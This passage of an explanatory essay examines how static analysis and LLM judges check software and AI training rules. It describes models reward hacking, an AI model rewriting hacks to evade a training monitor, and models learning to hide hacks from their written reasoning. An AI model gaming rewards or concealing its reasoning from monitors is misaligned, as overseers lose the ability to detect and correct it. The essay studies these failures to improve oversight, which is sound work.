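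Abrokwah and Ghaleb also had people settle 295 answers from disputed cases, on which the four models were right between 22 and 49 per cent of the time. The models probably did better on the rest. Agreement with other models was a poor guide to accuracy here. Gemma had the highest agreement rate but was right only 25 per cent of the time, less than the one in three expected from guessing among three answers.

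The scoring also made results harder to dispute. If the models disagreed and neither GPT-5 nor a human reviewer settled the matter, the study counted the workflow as non-compliant, so a project could fail a criterion even if no one had identified a fault in its file.

### How kappa corrects for chance

Abrokwah and Ghaleb summarise the agreement among the four models with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.28. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. For two judges:

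κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept its own overall proportion of passes and failures. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Fleiss' version covers more than two judges.

Suppose two judges each check 100 workflows for exposed passwords and another 100 for unclear job names. Exposed passwords are rare, while unclear names are common:

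| | Exposed passwords | Unclear names |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges pass the workflow | 82 | 42 |
| Only judge A fails it | 8 | 8 |
| Only judge B fails it | 8 | 8 |
| Both judges fail it | 2 | 42 |
| Raw agreement (pₒ) | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance (pₑ) | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

In the check for exposed passwords, each judge passes 90 workflows and fails 10. Chance alone would give agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent, so the observed 84 per cent is barely better. Only two workflows fail under both judges. Switching judges would therefore replace eight of the ten failures, but an auditor who saw only the raw agreement might think that either judge would do.

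The models often disagreed on the GitHub workflows, so rare faults don't explain the low kappa there. In other work, two people labelling security warnings agreed on 86 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.73. That task was different, and people can disagree badly about vague rules, so the comparison does not prove that people would have done better on the 30 criteria.

### Finding faults from a written rule

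The evaluation of SpecDetect4ML, the machine-learning linter, gives a more direct comparison with static analysis, because the models and the linter applied the same 22 rules. Mahmoudi and colleagues report these results:

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SpecDetect4ML | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 92% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88% | 29% |

When a model reported a fault, it was about as likely to be right as the linter, but it missed far more faults. The models did better where the evidence was in one place and worse where it was spread out or something was absent. They also took between two and six times as long.

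Part of the gap comes from the test's design, in which each model saw limited extracts of code, answered once and could not search the project. Mahmoudi and colleagues describe this as a conservative baseline, and an agent that can open other files might find much more. But even the linter's simpler mode, which checks one file at a time, found more than any of the models. A linter also applies every rule to every line, whereas a model can miss a rule or a line without leaving any sign.

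### Dismissing false alarms

A more common use of language models is to separate real warnings from false ones in the output of a conventional tool, which could save a great deal of work. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, report that developers at the Chinese company Tencent spend 10 to 20 minutes on each warning, and that over three-quarters of the warnings in their sample were false. A model can assess a warning for at most 12 cents.

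The risk is that the model also dismisses real faults. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, tested agents on a collection of small Java programs written to contain particular weaknesses or to resemble programs that do. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, used 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of them real bugs. In each row of this table, the model makes the final decision:

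| Filter | Source | False alarms removed | Real faults dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | Xiong and Zhang | about 94% | 22% |
| LLM4PFA with four different models | Du and colleagues | 94–98% | 12–25% |
| BugLens with GPT-5.5 | Li and colleagues | 79% | 35% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | Li and colleagues | 78% | 45% |
| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | Li and colleagues | 77% | 28% |

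Telling Codex to be careful helped with almost no drawback, but it still dismissed 11 of the 40 bugs. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and Marefat, 2025) reports the most favourable result. Its best models had precision and recall above 90 per cent, partly on the same Java collection that Xiong and Zhang used. The system gives the model specific knowledge about each type of weakness, which may account for some of the difference.

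In Xiong and Zhang's test, the errors were concentrated in a few types of weakness. The agent dismissed about 1 per cent of the real cases in which an attacker could insert database commands, but 77 per cent of the real cases of weak encryption and 85 per cent of the real cases of weak hashing (a way of scrambling data such as passwords). It sometimes treated warnings about weak encryption and hashing as advice on good practice instead of reports of real vulnerabilities. If a company's policy bans a weak algorithm outright, every use breaks the policy, even one that an attacker could not exploit. A model that filters the warnings could still dismiss correct ones because the use did not seem exploitable.

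People also dismiss correct warnings, as Coverity's customers did. These studies can't show whether the models are worse at this than people, because they treated people's judgments as the correct answers. A filter that keeps three-quarters of the real faults may be a clear improvement for a developer who would otherwise ignore all the warnings, but an auditor who relied on it would miss the faults it removed as well as those the original tool never reported.

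### Anthropic's checks on training environments

An environment combines a reinforcement-learning task with its reward function. Before training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked its environments for reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task properly, and for prompts inconsistent with the reward. For example, a prompt might ask for a general solution when the reward depends only on three known test cases.

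The process found numerous faults, including potential reward hacks, and Anthropic fixed them before training. But the company did not quantify how effective the process was, and it knows from the model's behaviour in training that some faulty environments got through. Without an estimate of how many faults there were, an outsider can't tell whether the check caught most of them.

In a separate evaluation, Anthropic looked for environments that might teach the model to seek power. It knew of no satisfactory precise definition to check them against, so it used a language model as the judge. An early version of Mythos Preview received information about how each environment worked and scored it out of 100 against a written rubric. One criterion was whether gaining resources or influence would help the model earn a high reward. No environment scored above 18. People reviewed every environment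 that scored above 5, as well as the 0.3 per cent for which the scoring failed, and found nothing concerning.

Nobody could have written this check as a lint rule. Anthropic published most of the prompt, so outsiders can criticise the criteria. The scores are harder to dispute because nothing defines what an 18 means. The human review could correct only scores that were too high, so an environment wrongly scored 3 would not have reached a person through this process. The judge was also an early version of the model in training, so the two might share blind spots. Anthropic could test for this by planting a few environments that clearly reward power-seeking and checking their scores.

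Anthropic did run such a test on a key component of the monitor that watches the model's attempts during training. It gave the component a set of realistic reward hacks and several datasets from earlier research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault leads to wider misbehaviour. The component reliably detected all the datasets and about 90 per cent of the reward hacks.

The 90 per cent figure is the share of tested hacks that the component detected. A hack counted as detected if the component flagged it often enough for Anthropic to treat it as a severe issue in training. The component can therefore miss many individual attempts and still detect the hack. If it flags only 30 per cent of the attempts that use a certain hack, and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses all of 20 such attempts is less than one in a thousand. Unstable verdicts matter much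 less here than at a gate, where a single verdict decides each case.

Repetition doesn't help if the judge misunderstands a whole type of behaviour. The component classed an attempt to misuse a tool as merely inefficient. It didn't reliably notice when a model completed only the graded part of a task, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it. It also missed a hack that the prompt had described as permissible. Anthropic sometimes includes such permission in training so that the model doesn't learn to misbehave more generally. Anthropic already knew about all of these hacks, so the result may not hold for new ones.

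### Letting something else decide

Developers can use a language model to interpret code without letting it make the final decision, as Li and colleagues did in a system called EVIDENT. Confirming a bug requires finding only one run of the program that triggers it, but dismissing a warning requires ruling out every such run. A sound static analyser can rule them out for a small piece of code, though not for a whole operating system. In EVIDENT, the language model writes a small program that sets up the relevant piece, and the analyser in Frama-C decides whether the error can occur there.

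A model and a human reviewer both dismissed a warning about a real bug in a driver. The driver rejects any number above 16, then uses the accepted number to control how much it writes into a list with 16 places. The check looks sufficient but fails because the driver applies it to a 64-bit number and then copies that number into a 32-bit variable. The number −(2³² − 17) passes the check because it is negative, but it becomes 17 in 32 bits, so the driver writes past the end of the list.

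A model could make the same mistake in the program it writes, such as assuming that the input lies between 0 and 16. EVIDENT therefore requires inputs to cover their full range, and fixed checks reject a setup that doesn't meet this requirement or that skips part of the suspicious path. With GPT-5.5, the system removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and dismissed none of the 40 real bugs. When the researchers let the model choose the input ranges and turned off the checks, the system dismissed nine real bugs. When they kept the full system but let the model make the final decision after seeing the analyser's results, it dismissed four and removed slightly fewer false alarms.

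The fixed checks don't prove that the model's setup is complete, and losing none of the 40 bugs is still compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 7 per cent. But the model's assumptions are now written down as code, so a programmer who disputes a dismissal can read the setup, point to a wrong assumption and rerun the analyser without the model.

This arrangement needs a precise property for the analyser to check, such as writing past the end of a list. For a vague criterion, a person has to confirm the model's verdict. Reviewing only the reported faults removes false alarms but doesn't catch the faults the model missed, so an auditor would also need to review a random sample of the cases the model passed.

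Reported savings in human work can also depend on leaving cases undecided. Abrokwah and Ghaleb used GPT-5 to settle the 988 checks on which their four models had split, and its answer agreed with a majority in 564 of them. They report that this cut the remaining manual reviews by 81 per cent, from 424 to 79. But those 79 were a sample, and the researchers left the other 345 cases unreviewed and excluded them from their later analysis. A company that had to give a verdict on every project would still need someone to decide those 345 cases.

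## The rule against rewarding written reasoning, and how it was broken

Some safety requirements are precise enough to check without a judge. For example, several AI companies have a rule that the reward function in reinforcement learning must not receive the model's written reasoning. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed that they had accidentally broken this rule in at least one training run. A linter should be well suited to checking it, because the rule concerns what one piece of software passes to another, and the known violations were accidental, so nobody was trying to hide them from a checker.

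### Why companies keep reasoning out of the reward

A model's written reasoning can reveal plans that its actions don't. OpenAI lists monitoring this reasoning as one of its layers of defence, along with safety training, behavioural testing and code review by agents. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, calls such monitoring a new but fragile opportunity. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains both the opportunity and the fragility. When a task is hard enough, a model needs to work through it in writing, so it can't easily leave out its real reasoning. But companies could lose readable reasoning by changing the training rewards or by adopting designs in which models reason in internal numbers instead of words.

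The rule matters because a penalty on reasoning that admits to cheating can remove the admission but not the cheating, as in OpenAI's 2025 experiment. To test how much feedback a model needs to get past a monitor, Anthropic took transcripts of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably caught and had Claude Mythos Preview rewrite them to be harder to detect. With a single attempt, the model lowered detection rates by 1 to 60 per cent, but the monitor still flagged every hack often enough to count as a severe issue. When the model could write five versions in each of up to ten rounds and read the monitor's explanations between rounds, it brought about 40 per cent of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard for the monitor because the company doesn't train models against it. That reassurance depends on Anthropic being able to keep a monitor's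 verdicts out of the reward.

A grader catches more cheating when it can read the model's reasoning, so a team that hides the reasoning to follow the rule loses a useful signal. The benefit comes later and goes mostly to other people, such as those who monitor the finished model. Companies therefore can't expect every team to follow the rule out of self-interest. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) described refraining from training on the model's reasoning as a continuing practice, but a coding error could still lead to training on it.

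### A rule about information flow

Let x be the task, c the model's reasoning, a its answer together with any actions it takes, and r the reward. The strictest version of the rule is that

r(x, c, a) = r(x, c′, a)

for every task, every answer and any two pieces of reasoning c and c′. Computer scientists call this property noninterference. Replacing the reasoning with any other text must leave the reward unchanged.

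Training can still change how the model reasons. Reinforcement learning makes a whole high-scoring attempt more likely, and the probability of an attempt is a product:

P(c, a | x) = P(c | x) · P(a | x, c)

Reasoning that leads to good answers therefore becomes more likely, which is how models learn to reason better. The rule only forbids rewarding the reasoning for how it reads.

An auditor can check this rule without knowing anything about the weights, because any violation is in the reward code or in the data that code receives. The first premise of the case for transfer, that some artefact shows a reader what matters, therefore holds for this rule. But the reward code doesn't show whether the finished model reasons honestly, because that depends on what the model learned.

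### Three disclosures in 2026

In April, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The code sometimes included preference models, which score answers by how good people would find them. The error affected training on operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It also affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

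Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. The model did equally well on mathematics problems when testers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it probably wasn't hiding information in its choice of words, at least in mathematics. The SHADE-Arena test measures whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8 per cent of attempts with long reasoning, compared with about 0 per cent for previous models. This suggests that it has slightly more control over what it writes, but the error may not be the reason, since Mythos Preview is also much more capable and its immediate predecessor was trained with the same error.

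OpenAI's disclosure followed in May. Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, saw an early draft and published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to the review, OpenAI had built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought (CoT), and ran it over past training. The system found that some graders, which are language models that score transcripts, had been able to read the reasoning of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the trajectories (the records of single attempts).

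Only the third case has a measured effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. Section 3.4.5.2 of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the figures. The run was small and not part of any production model. By its end, words associated with hacking appeared 61 per cent less often, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking had become 26 per cent more common. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

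If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and silent hacks rose from 11 to 46. Anyone counting only suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the reward, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the silence. The evidence comes from one small run and one comparison, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

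### A check in four steps

The following check is an illustration and not any company's actual code. It begins with a reward function that breaks the rule openly:

```python
def reward(ep):                          # ep is one episode
    text = ep.reasoning + ep.answer
    return grader(ep.task, text)
```

A static data-flow rule can catch this. Someone marks `ep.reasoning` as the source and the grader's input as a forbidden destination. The tool then traces values from one to the other, much as the leakage analysis by Yang and colleagues traces test data into training. Here it warns that `text` contains the reasoning. The rule needs no training run and covers every environment whose code the tool can parse, including one that supplies only a few episodes.

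The rule depends on the reasoning having a name of its own. Many programs keep an entire transcript in one string and separate it later:

```python
def reward(task, transcript):            # reasoning and answer together
    answer = transcript.split(END_OF_REASONING)[-1]
    return grader(task, answer)
```

If the tool treats the whole transcript as reasoning, it warns about this function, even though the second line is meant to remove the reasoning. The team would probably tell the tool to trust that line. But a model that reaches its length limit while still reasoning never writes the marker that ends the reasoning. Python's `split` then leaves the string whole, and the grader receives all the reasoning. The code is correct for most episodes and wrong for a few, depending on what the model writes. SpecDetect4ML missed every fault of this kind.

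The next step is therefore to watch the data while training runs. The software that generates the transcript knows which tokens are reasoning, so it can put a random string among them, in a copy that only the reward code receives:

```python
mark = secrets.token_hex(8)              # 16 random characters
marked = add_mark(transcript, mark)      # only inside the reasoning

def guarded_grader(task, text):
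    if mark in text:
        raise RuntimeError("reasoning reached the grader")
    return grader(task, text)
```

If the function receives `marked` and fails to remove the reasoning, the run stops before the grader gives a score. The random string is too long to turn up by chance, so false alarms should be very rare. The guard catches the missing end marker as long as every grader has the guard and `add_mark` places the string throughout the reasoning, in case the code passes on only part of the reasoning.

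The guard misses reasoning that reaches the reward in another form. An environment might send the grader a summary of the transcript, and the summary would leave out the random characters. It might also deduct points for long transcripts, which makes the reward depend on the length of the reasoning even though no grader reads it. The length penalty breaks the rule as strictly defined, but a company may want it because long reasoning is expensive. Somebody has to decide whether the rule forbids it, and two companies that decide differently could both report that they follow the rule.

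Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* proposes a test that covers summaries and lengths as well. It takes random episodes, alters the reasoning, leaves everything else as it was, and looks at whether the reward changes:

```python
before = reward(task, join(reasoning, answer))
after  = reward(task, join(altered, answer))
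```

This test applies the definition of noninterference to one pair of texts. If the reward code always gives the same score to the same input, a single difference in score proves a violation. Equal scores are much weaker evidence of compliance, because a grader that deducts points only when the reasoning contains an admission of cheating will score two harmless paragraphs about algebra equally. The tester should therefore also try an alteration that contains an admission.

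Each step gives a repeatable result if ordinary code computes the reward. If a language model does the grading, the tester has to separate the effect of the reasoning from the noise in the model's scores. Redwood Research expects that a tester could automatically detect effects larger than the noise. Smaller effects could still be missed.

An engineer could also avoid most of these problems by redesigning the system so that the reward code runs as a separate program and receives only the task and the answer. The reward code then has no reasoning to leak, and one shared piece of code separates the answer from the reasoning for every environment. The check has to cover that shared code and confirm that every environment uses it. SafeTensors applies the same idea to model files.

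### How many episodes to read

A person can also take random episodes and read exactly what the reward function received. If a share p of episodes is faulty and the reader checks n of them, the chance of seeing at least one faulty episode is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance, n has to be about 3/p when p is small. The table applies this to the faults that Anthropic and OpenAI reported, including an earlier Anthropic error that Redwood Research puts at under 0.01 per cent of samples:

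| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Anthropic's three models) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (the earlier error in Opus 4.6, at most) | 1% | about 30,000 |

Reading 100 episodes takes perhaps a day, and it would almost certainly have exposed the fault that affected three of Anthropic's models. Redwood Research makes the same point but adds the condition that someone must have told the reader to look for exposed reasoning. A reader who is checking whether the scores are fair might see the reasoning in the grader's input and think it belongs there. If readers recognise the fault only half the time, they would catch it in 4 per cent of episodes instead of 8, and the chance of finding it at least once in 100 episodes would still be 98 per cent.

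The formula assumes that the episodes are drawn independently from the whole of training, but faults in reward code usually cluster. When an environment's code passes on the reasoning, it normally does so in every episode from that environment. Suppose all environments are equally large and 8 per cent of them are faulty. If the 100 episodes come from only ten environments, ten from each, the reader has in effect checked only ten environments, and the chance of including a faulty one falls to 57 per cent. Anthropic's error affected only three areas, so a sample of coding tasks would have missed it however large it was.

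Someone who knows about the clusters can read one episode from each environment. In a run with 1,000 environments, reading those 1,000 episodes finds every environment that always exposes the reasoning, even one that supplies only 0.01 per cent of the run's episodes. Random sampling would need about 30,000 episodes for a good chance of finding that one. The method also works before training, when, as Redwood Research notes, a company may not yet have a representative sample of its environments. It can still miss a fault that appears in only some of an environment's episodes, such as the one caused by the missing end marker.

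Faults can also cluster in time. The earlier error in Opus 4.6 mainly affected episodes near the end of training, and Redwood Research suggests auditing such influential periods separately. If 0.01 per cent of all episodes were faulty and they all fell within the last hundredth of the run, they would make up 1 per cent of that period. A random sample of about 300 episodes from that period would then have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty episode.

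### Redwood's criticism of the process

None of these checks is difficult, and Redwood Research bases its criticism on that. It estimates that noticing the fault in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood hasn't seen the company's training code, so these are guesses, but even if the work took ten times as long, it would cost little compared with training a leading model.

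The review counts three incidents at Anthropic. With Claude Opus 4, the company exposed the reasoning to oversight, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid this. The other two incidents were separate technical errors affecting Opus 4.6, the one near the end of training and the larger one that also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after noticing the smaller error. Instead, the larger error continued into the next model. The third premise of the case for transfer, that people act on warnings, must therefore be stronger for rules like this one, because fixing the fault that a warning describes is not enough if the same mistake can occur in hundreds of other places.

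Redwood Research speculates that the rule was broken because many groups at Anthropic probably write environments in parallel, any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and perhaps nobody was responsible for preventing it. Anthropic's own evaluation of its environments didn't stop the affected ones from entering training.

Redwood Research notes that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning in its risk report, so protecting it was not a top priority, and doesn't take the incidents as typical of the company's safety work. It is more concerned that companies could make a similar mistake with other things they mean to keep out of training, such as alignment tests, which could make a dangerous model look safe. It also expects such mistakes to become more common as AI agents take over more of the development work, because agents mainly try to do well in ways that training might check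 and could easily overlook a requirement to keep something out of training.

In the same review, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure, citing o3, which often wrote openly that it intended to misbehave. OpenAI's scan later found that graders had read the reasoning of other models. The praise was reasonable given what outsiders could see, but o3's frank reasoning turned out to be poor evidence about how its successors were trained.

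### How far OpenAI's evidence reassures

After finding the fault, OpenAI investigated whether it had done any damage and concluded that substantial effects were unlikely. Redwood Research mostly agrees, writing that the evidence removes 80 per cent of the additional concern Redwood would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models.

OpenAI offered two main arguments. The first is that giving the graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores. The second is that the models' monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning, stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant to compare the scores and found no difference, but it didn't do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

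These results rule out a large effect, but small ones are harder to exclude because the graders are noisy. A grader that saw the reasoning agreed with one that didn't about as often as two graders without access agreed when their prompts differed slightly. Redwood Research supposes that the latter pair might disagree 3 per cent of the time, which would make it hard to detect an additional percentage point of disagreement caused by the reasoning. By the usual statistical standards (5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power), a tester would need about 5,300 comparisons of each kind to distinguish a disagreement rate of 4 per cent from one of 3 per cent, and about 460,000 to distinguish 3.1 per cent from 3. The fifth premise, that the same input always gets the same verdict, does not hold for the grader, which limits what anyone can learn about the rule.

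A small effect could still matter because the training runs are large. Redwood Research guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If 1.5 per cent of them came from affected trajectories, and access to the reasoning changed the score in 1 per cent of those, the pressure would have applied to 1.5 billion tokens. That may be more reinforcement learning than almost any published study has used to test how quickly such pressure damages readable reasoning. The comparison assumes that a weak signal spread over many episodes changes a model about as much as a strong signal in proportionally fewer episodes, which Redwood Research considers plausible but can't confirm.

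The review describes a hypothetical case in which the evidence could mislead. The model mentions in its reasoning that it wants power in 0.1 per cent of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. The model learns to stop mentioning it, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stay the same. Those trajectories would make up 15 in a million of the total (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake), so somebody reading random episodes would need about 200,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Redwood Research estimates a probability of about 3 per cent that the training suppressed concerning statements of this sort. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

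Even then, a monitor would probably detect the model planning a harmful action, since the model would need to reason about the steps. The main loss would be early evidence that the model had harmful goals. Later models trained on its output might also learn to leave such goals out of their reasoning.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately made rewards depend on the written reasoning. All but one had more affected samples than any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, didn't change. Redwood Research finds this compelling for those properties. But a rare admission might disappear faster than a general tone, and Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments, measuring something closer to such admissions.

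OpenAI's conclusion looks very reasonable if its unexplained statements are true. But according to Redwood Research's review, a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting only favourable evidence would have no reason to be convinced. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, so the review also improved the evidence.

### Indirect pressure on the reasoning

OpenAI's detector may now reliably prevent training from directly rewarding written reasoning. The fourth premise, that work that follows a rule also achieves the rule's purpose, is more doubtful. This rule is meant to keep the reasoning informative, and training can shape reasoning even when no reward function takes it as input.

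Rewards on the answer can also shape the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. A model that learns to sound harmless in its answers may begin to sound harmless in its reasoning too. Redwood Research calls this spillover and notes that researchers have observed it. Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their thinking into their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that training is largely responsible. He doesn't blame the accidents for most of this. In his view, the models don't distinguish strongly between the reasoning and the answer, and sometimes do their thinking in the answer, where rewards are allowed. He also expects this kind of pressure to mainly affect what a model chooses to write down, and to do less to help it solve hard problems without writing.

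Another route is through text from earlier models. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview early on with transcripts from its predecessors, which had learned from transcripts of still older models. Some of the oldest models in that chain had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also filtered some of these transcripts with tools that could read the reasoning. It reports this exception to the rule alongside the technical error. A lint rule could flag training data from an affected model if the company recorded which model wrote each transcript. But if every recent model descends from an affected one, the lint rule would flag nearly every transcript without showing how much harm any of them did.

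Technical settings can also affect written reasoning. Golechha, Black and Bloom, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit them. The models learned to exploit them anyway during reinforcement learning. In one run, the researchers used a KL penalty, a common way to keep a model's probabilities close to their starting values. That model's reasoning didn't match what it did, while a model trained without the penalty reasoned openly about the hacks. Two runs are little evidence, but there is a plausible explanation. If the penalty covers the reasoning, it keeps the text close to what the original model would have written, and the original model would rarely have written out a plan to cheat. This can happen without any grader reading the reasoning, so all four steps of the check would pass.

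Finding these effects requires running the model. OpenAI has added monitorability results to the system cards of several models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, and released datasets and code so that other companies can report theirs. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* offers an easier method, in which a language model rates whether a reader can follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer (coverage). Reasoning that omits an unflattering motive could still score well on both.

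According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any other current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. Redwood Research thinks spillover and training on older models' text are plausibly more important than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI, so it warns company staff and outside campaigners against focusing too much on the rule.

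## What a passed check proves to an outsider

The last premise of the case for transfer is that a pass supports a claim an outsider can rely on. Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot, and the seller certifies that every training file passed a check for personal data. The hospital might take the certificate to mean any of these things:

- *The files follow the rule.* A program searched them for e-mail addresses, telephone numbers and similar patterns, and found none.
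- *The rule serves its purpose.* The files contain no private information about identifiable people.
- *The system is safe enough.* The chatbot will not reveal private information when patients use it.

The certificate directly supports only the claim about patterns. A sentence about the illness of a village's only doctor would pass the search even though it identifies someone. A chatbot trained on clean files could still reveal one patient's information to another if the hospital connected it to patient records.

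Confidence falls with each step from the pattern to safety. Suppose the hospital is 99 per cent sure that the files follow the rule, 80 per cent sure that files that follow it contain no private information, and 70 per cent sure that a chatbot trained on such files is safe. The probability that all three claims hold is 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 55 per cent. A perfect check of the rule would raise it only to 56 per cent. The chatbot might also be safe for other reasons, but the certificate doesn't provide evidence of them.

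### MISRA C

Mandatory coding standards are a close precedent for such certificates. MISRA C, for example, is a set of rules for writing C in systems where a fault can hurt people. It bans parts of the language that programmers often get wrong. A consortium of British car-industry companies published it in 1998, and other industries adopted it widely.

According to *Toyota*, an article by PVS-Studio, which sells a code checker, the 2012 edition of MISRA C has 143 rules that a static analyser can check. Another 16 "directives" leave more room for interpretation or concern a team's procedures. The standard also marks some rules as undecidable, meaning that no tool can check them correctly in every program.

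Embedded Computing Design's *Developing a safe, secure system* compares the MISRA C and CERT C coding standards. On one issue, MISRA forbids the risky construction, whereas CERT C tells developers to "be aware" of the risk. A tool can find a forbidden construction, but it can't check whether a developer is aware of a risk. MISRA's rule is checkable because it bans the construction even where a careful programmer could have used it safely.

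Customers demand that suppliers comply with coding rules because faulty software has cost them money. InformIT's *Coding Guidelines* describes the benefit as confidence that the supplier has avoided at least some commonly known faults. Even this modest confidence is justified only if the rules are related to faults.

### Whether violations predicted faults

Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, tested that assumption on the chip maker NXP's software for a card that lets phones receive television. The developers had not used a coding standard, so the violations were still in the code. The researchers ran a MISRA checker on 214 versions of the software and tracked each violation across them. A violation counted as a hit if a programmer changed or deleted its line to fix a recorded fault.

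Programmers had changed about 17 per cent of all lines to fix faults, so that would be the hit rate for lines picked at random. The code broke 72 of the standard's 141 rules. Nine of these rules did better than random choice in the study's statistical test, with hit rates between 24 and 50 per cent. Twenty-nine rules had no hits.

The count of nine rules may be too high, because four of them had only two violations each, one of which was a hit. Two lines picked at random would include at least one hit 31 per cent of the time (1 − 0.83²), so this is weak evidence that those four rules predict anything.

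For another nine rules, violations became more common as faults became rarer, because programmers kept adding violations while they fixed faults. One of these rules was also among the nine that did better than random choice. Its violations marked faulty lines fairly well, but their total number was a misleading guide to the state of the project.

Complying with a rule can also do harm, since any change to working code may introduce a fault. Boogerd and Moonen cite earlier research by Adams that put the chance at 15 per cent for each correction. Of the 72 rules, 61 had hit rates lower than that, so making all the code comply might have made it less reliable. The comparison is rough because Adams's figure comes from other software, and some violations may have marked faults that nobody had found by the end of the project. The argument also applies much less to a team that follows the rules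 from the start, because it has no old code to change.

Boogerd and Moonen (2009), in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults*, repeated the work on a larger and more mature component of NXP's television software. This time, 10 of 88 rules predicted faulty lines better than chance, and 15 correlated negatively with faults across releases. They suggest the negative correlations could arise when a programmer fixes a fault and adds a comment about it in a style that MISRA forbids, so that violations rise as faults fall.

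The later paper reports only one rule that predicted faults in both projects, though the published tables show a second. The rule it names, 8.1, requires a function's declaration to be visible wherever the function is defined or called, which guards against the mismatched calls that led Johnson to write lint. The other rules that predicted faults differed between the two projects, even though both were at the same company, so a customer has little reason to assume that a rule that predicted faults elsewhere will do so for a new supplier.

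Boogerd and Moonen also used the ten best rules to rank files by how likely they were to contain faults. They could not predict faults in files with no violations, and they recommend treating those files as uninspected rather than sound. A certificate of full compliance covers only files with no violations. MISRA may still make code easier to read or to move between machines, but these studies did not test that.

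### Infusion pumps

Regulators have used static analysis as one source of evidence among several. Between 2005 and 2009, manufacturers recalled infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids to patients, 87 times. The FDA, the US medical-device regulator, concluded that many of the problems appeared to come from deficient design and engineering.

The FDA had traditionally looked at how manufacturers develop software and at tests of the finished system. On a page about its pump research, the FDA says that assessing the development process gives "only indirect insight" into the software, and that only the simplest systems can be tested comprehensively. It therefore studied static analysis of pump software, which can exceed 100,000 lines of code. The FDA describes this as an addition to code review, testing and simulation. It also worked with universities on a list of hazards and a reference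 safety specification for pumps, which is the kind of document a proof tool needs.

Static analysis of a pump's software is fairly direct evidence about the pump, since that code controls it. Static analysis of an AI training pipeline examines how a company made the model, so it is closer to the process evidence that the FDA found too indirect.

### Toyota's engine software

After reports that Toyota cars had accelerated without the driver intending it, NASA engineers examined the 2005 Camry's engine software for the US road-safety regulator. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* describes how they used static analysers, simulations and a method that explores a model of the software's possible states.

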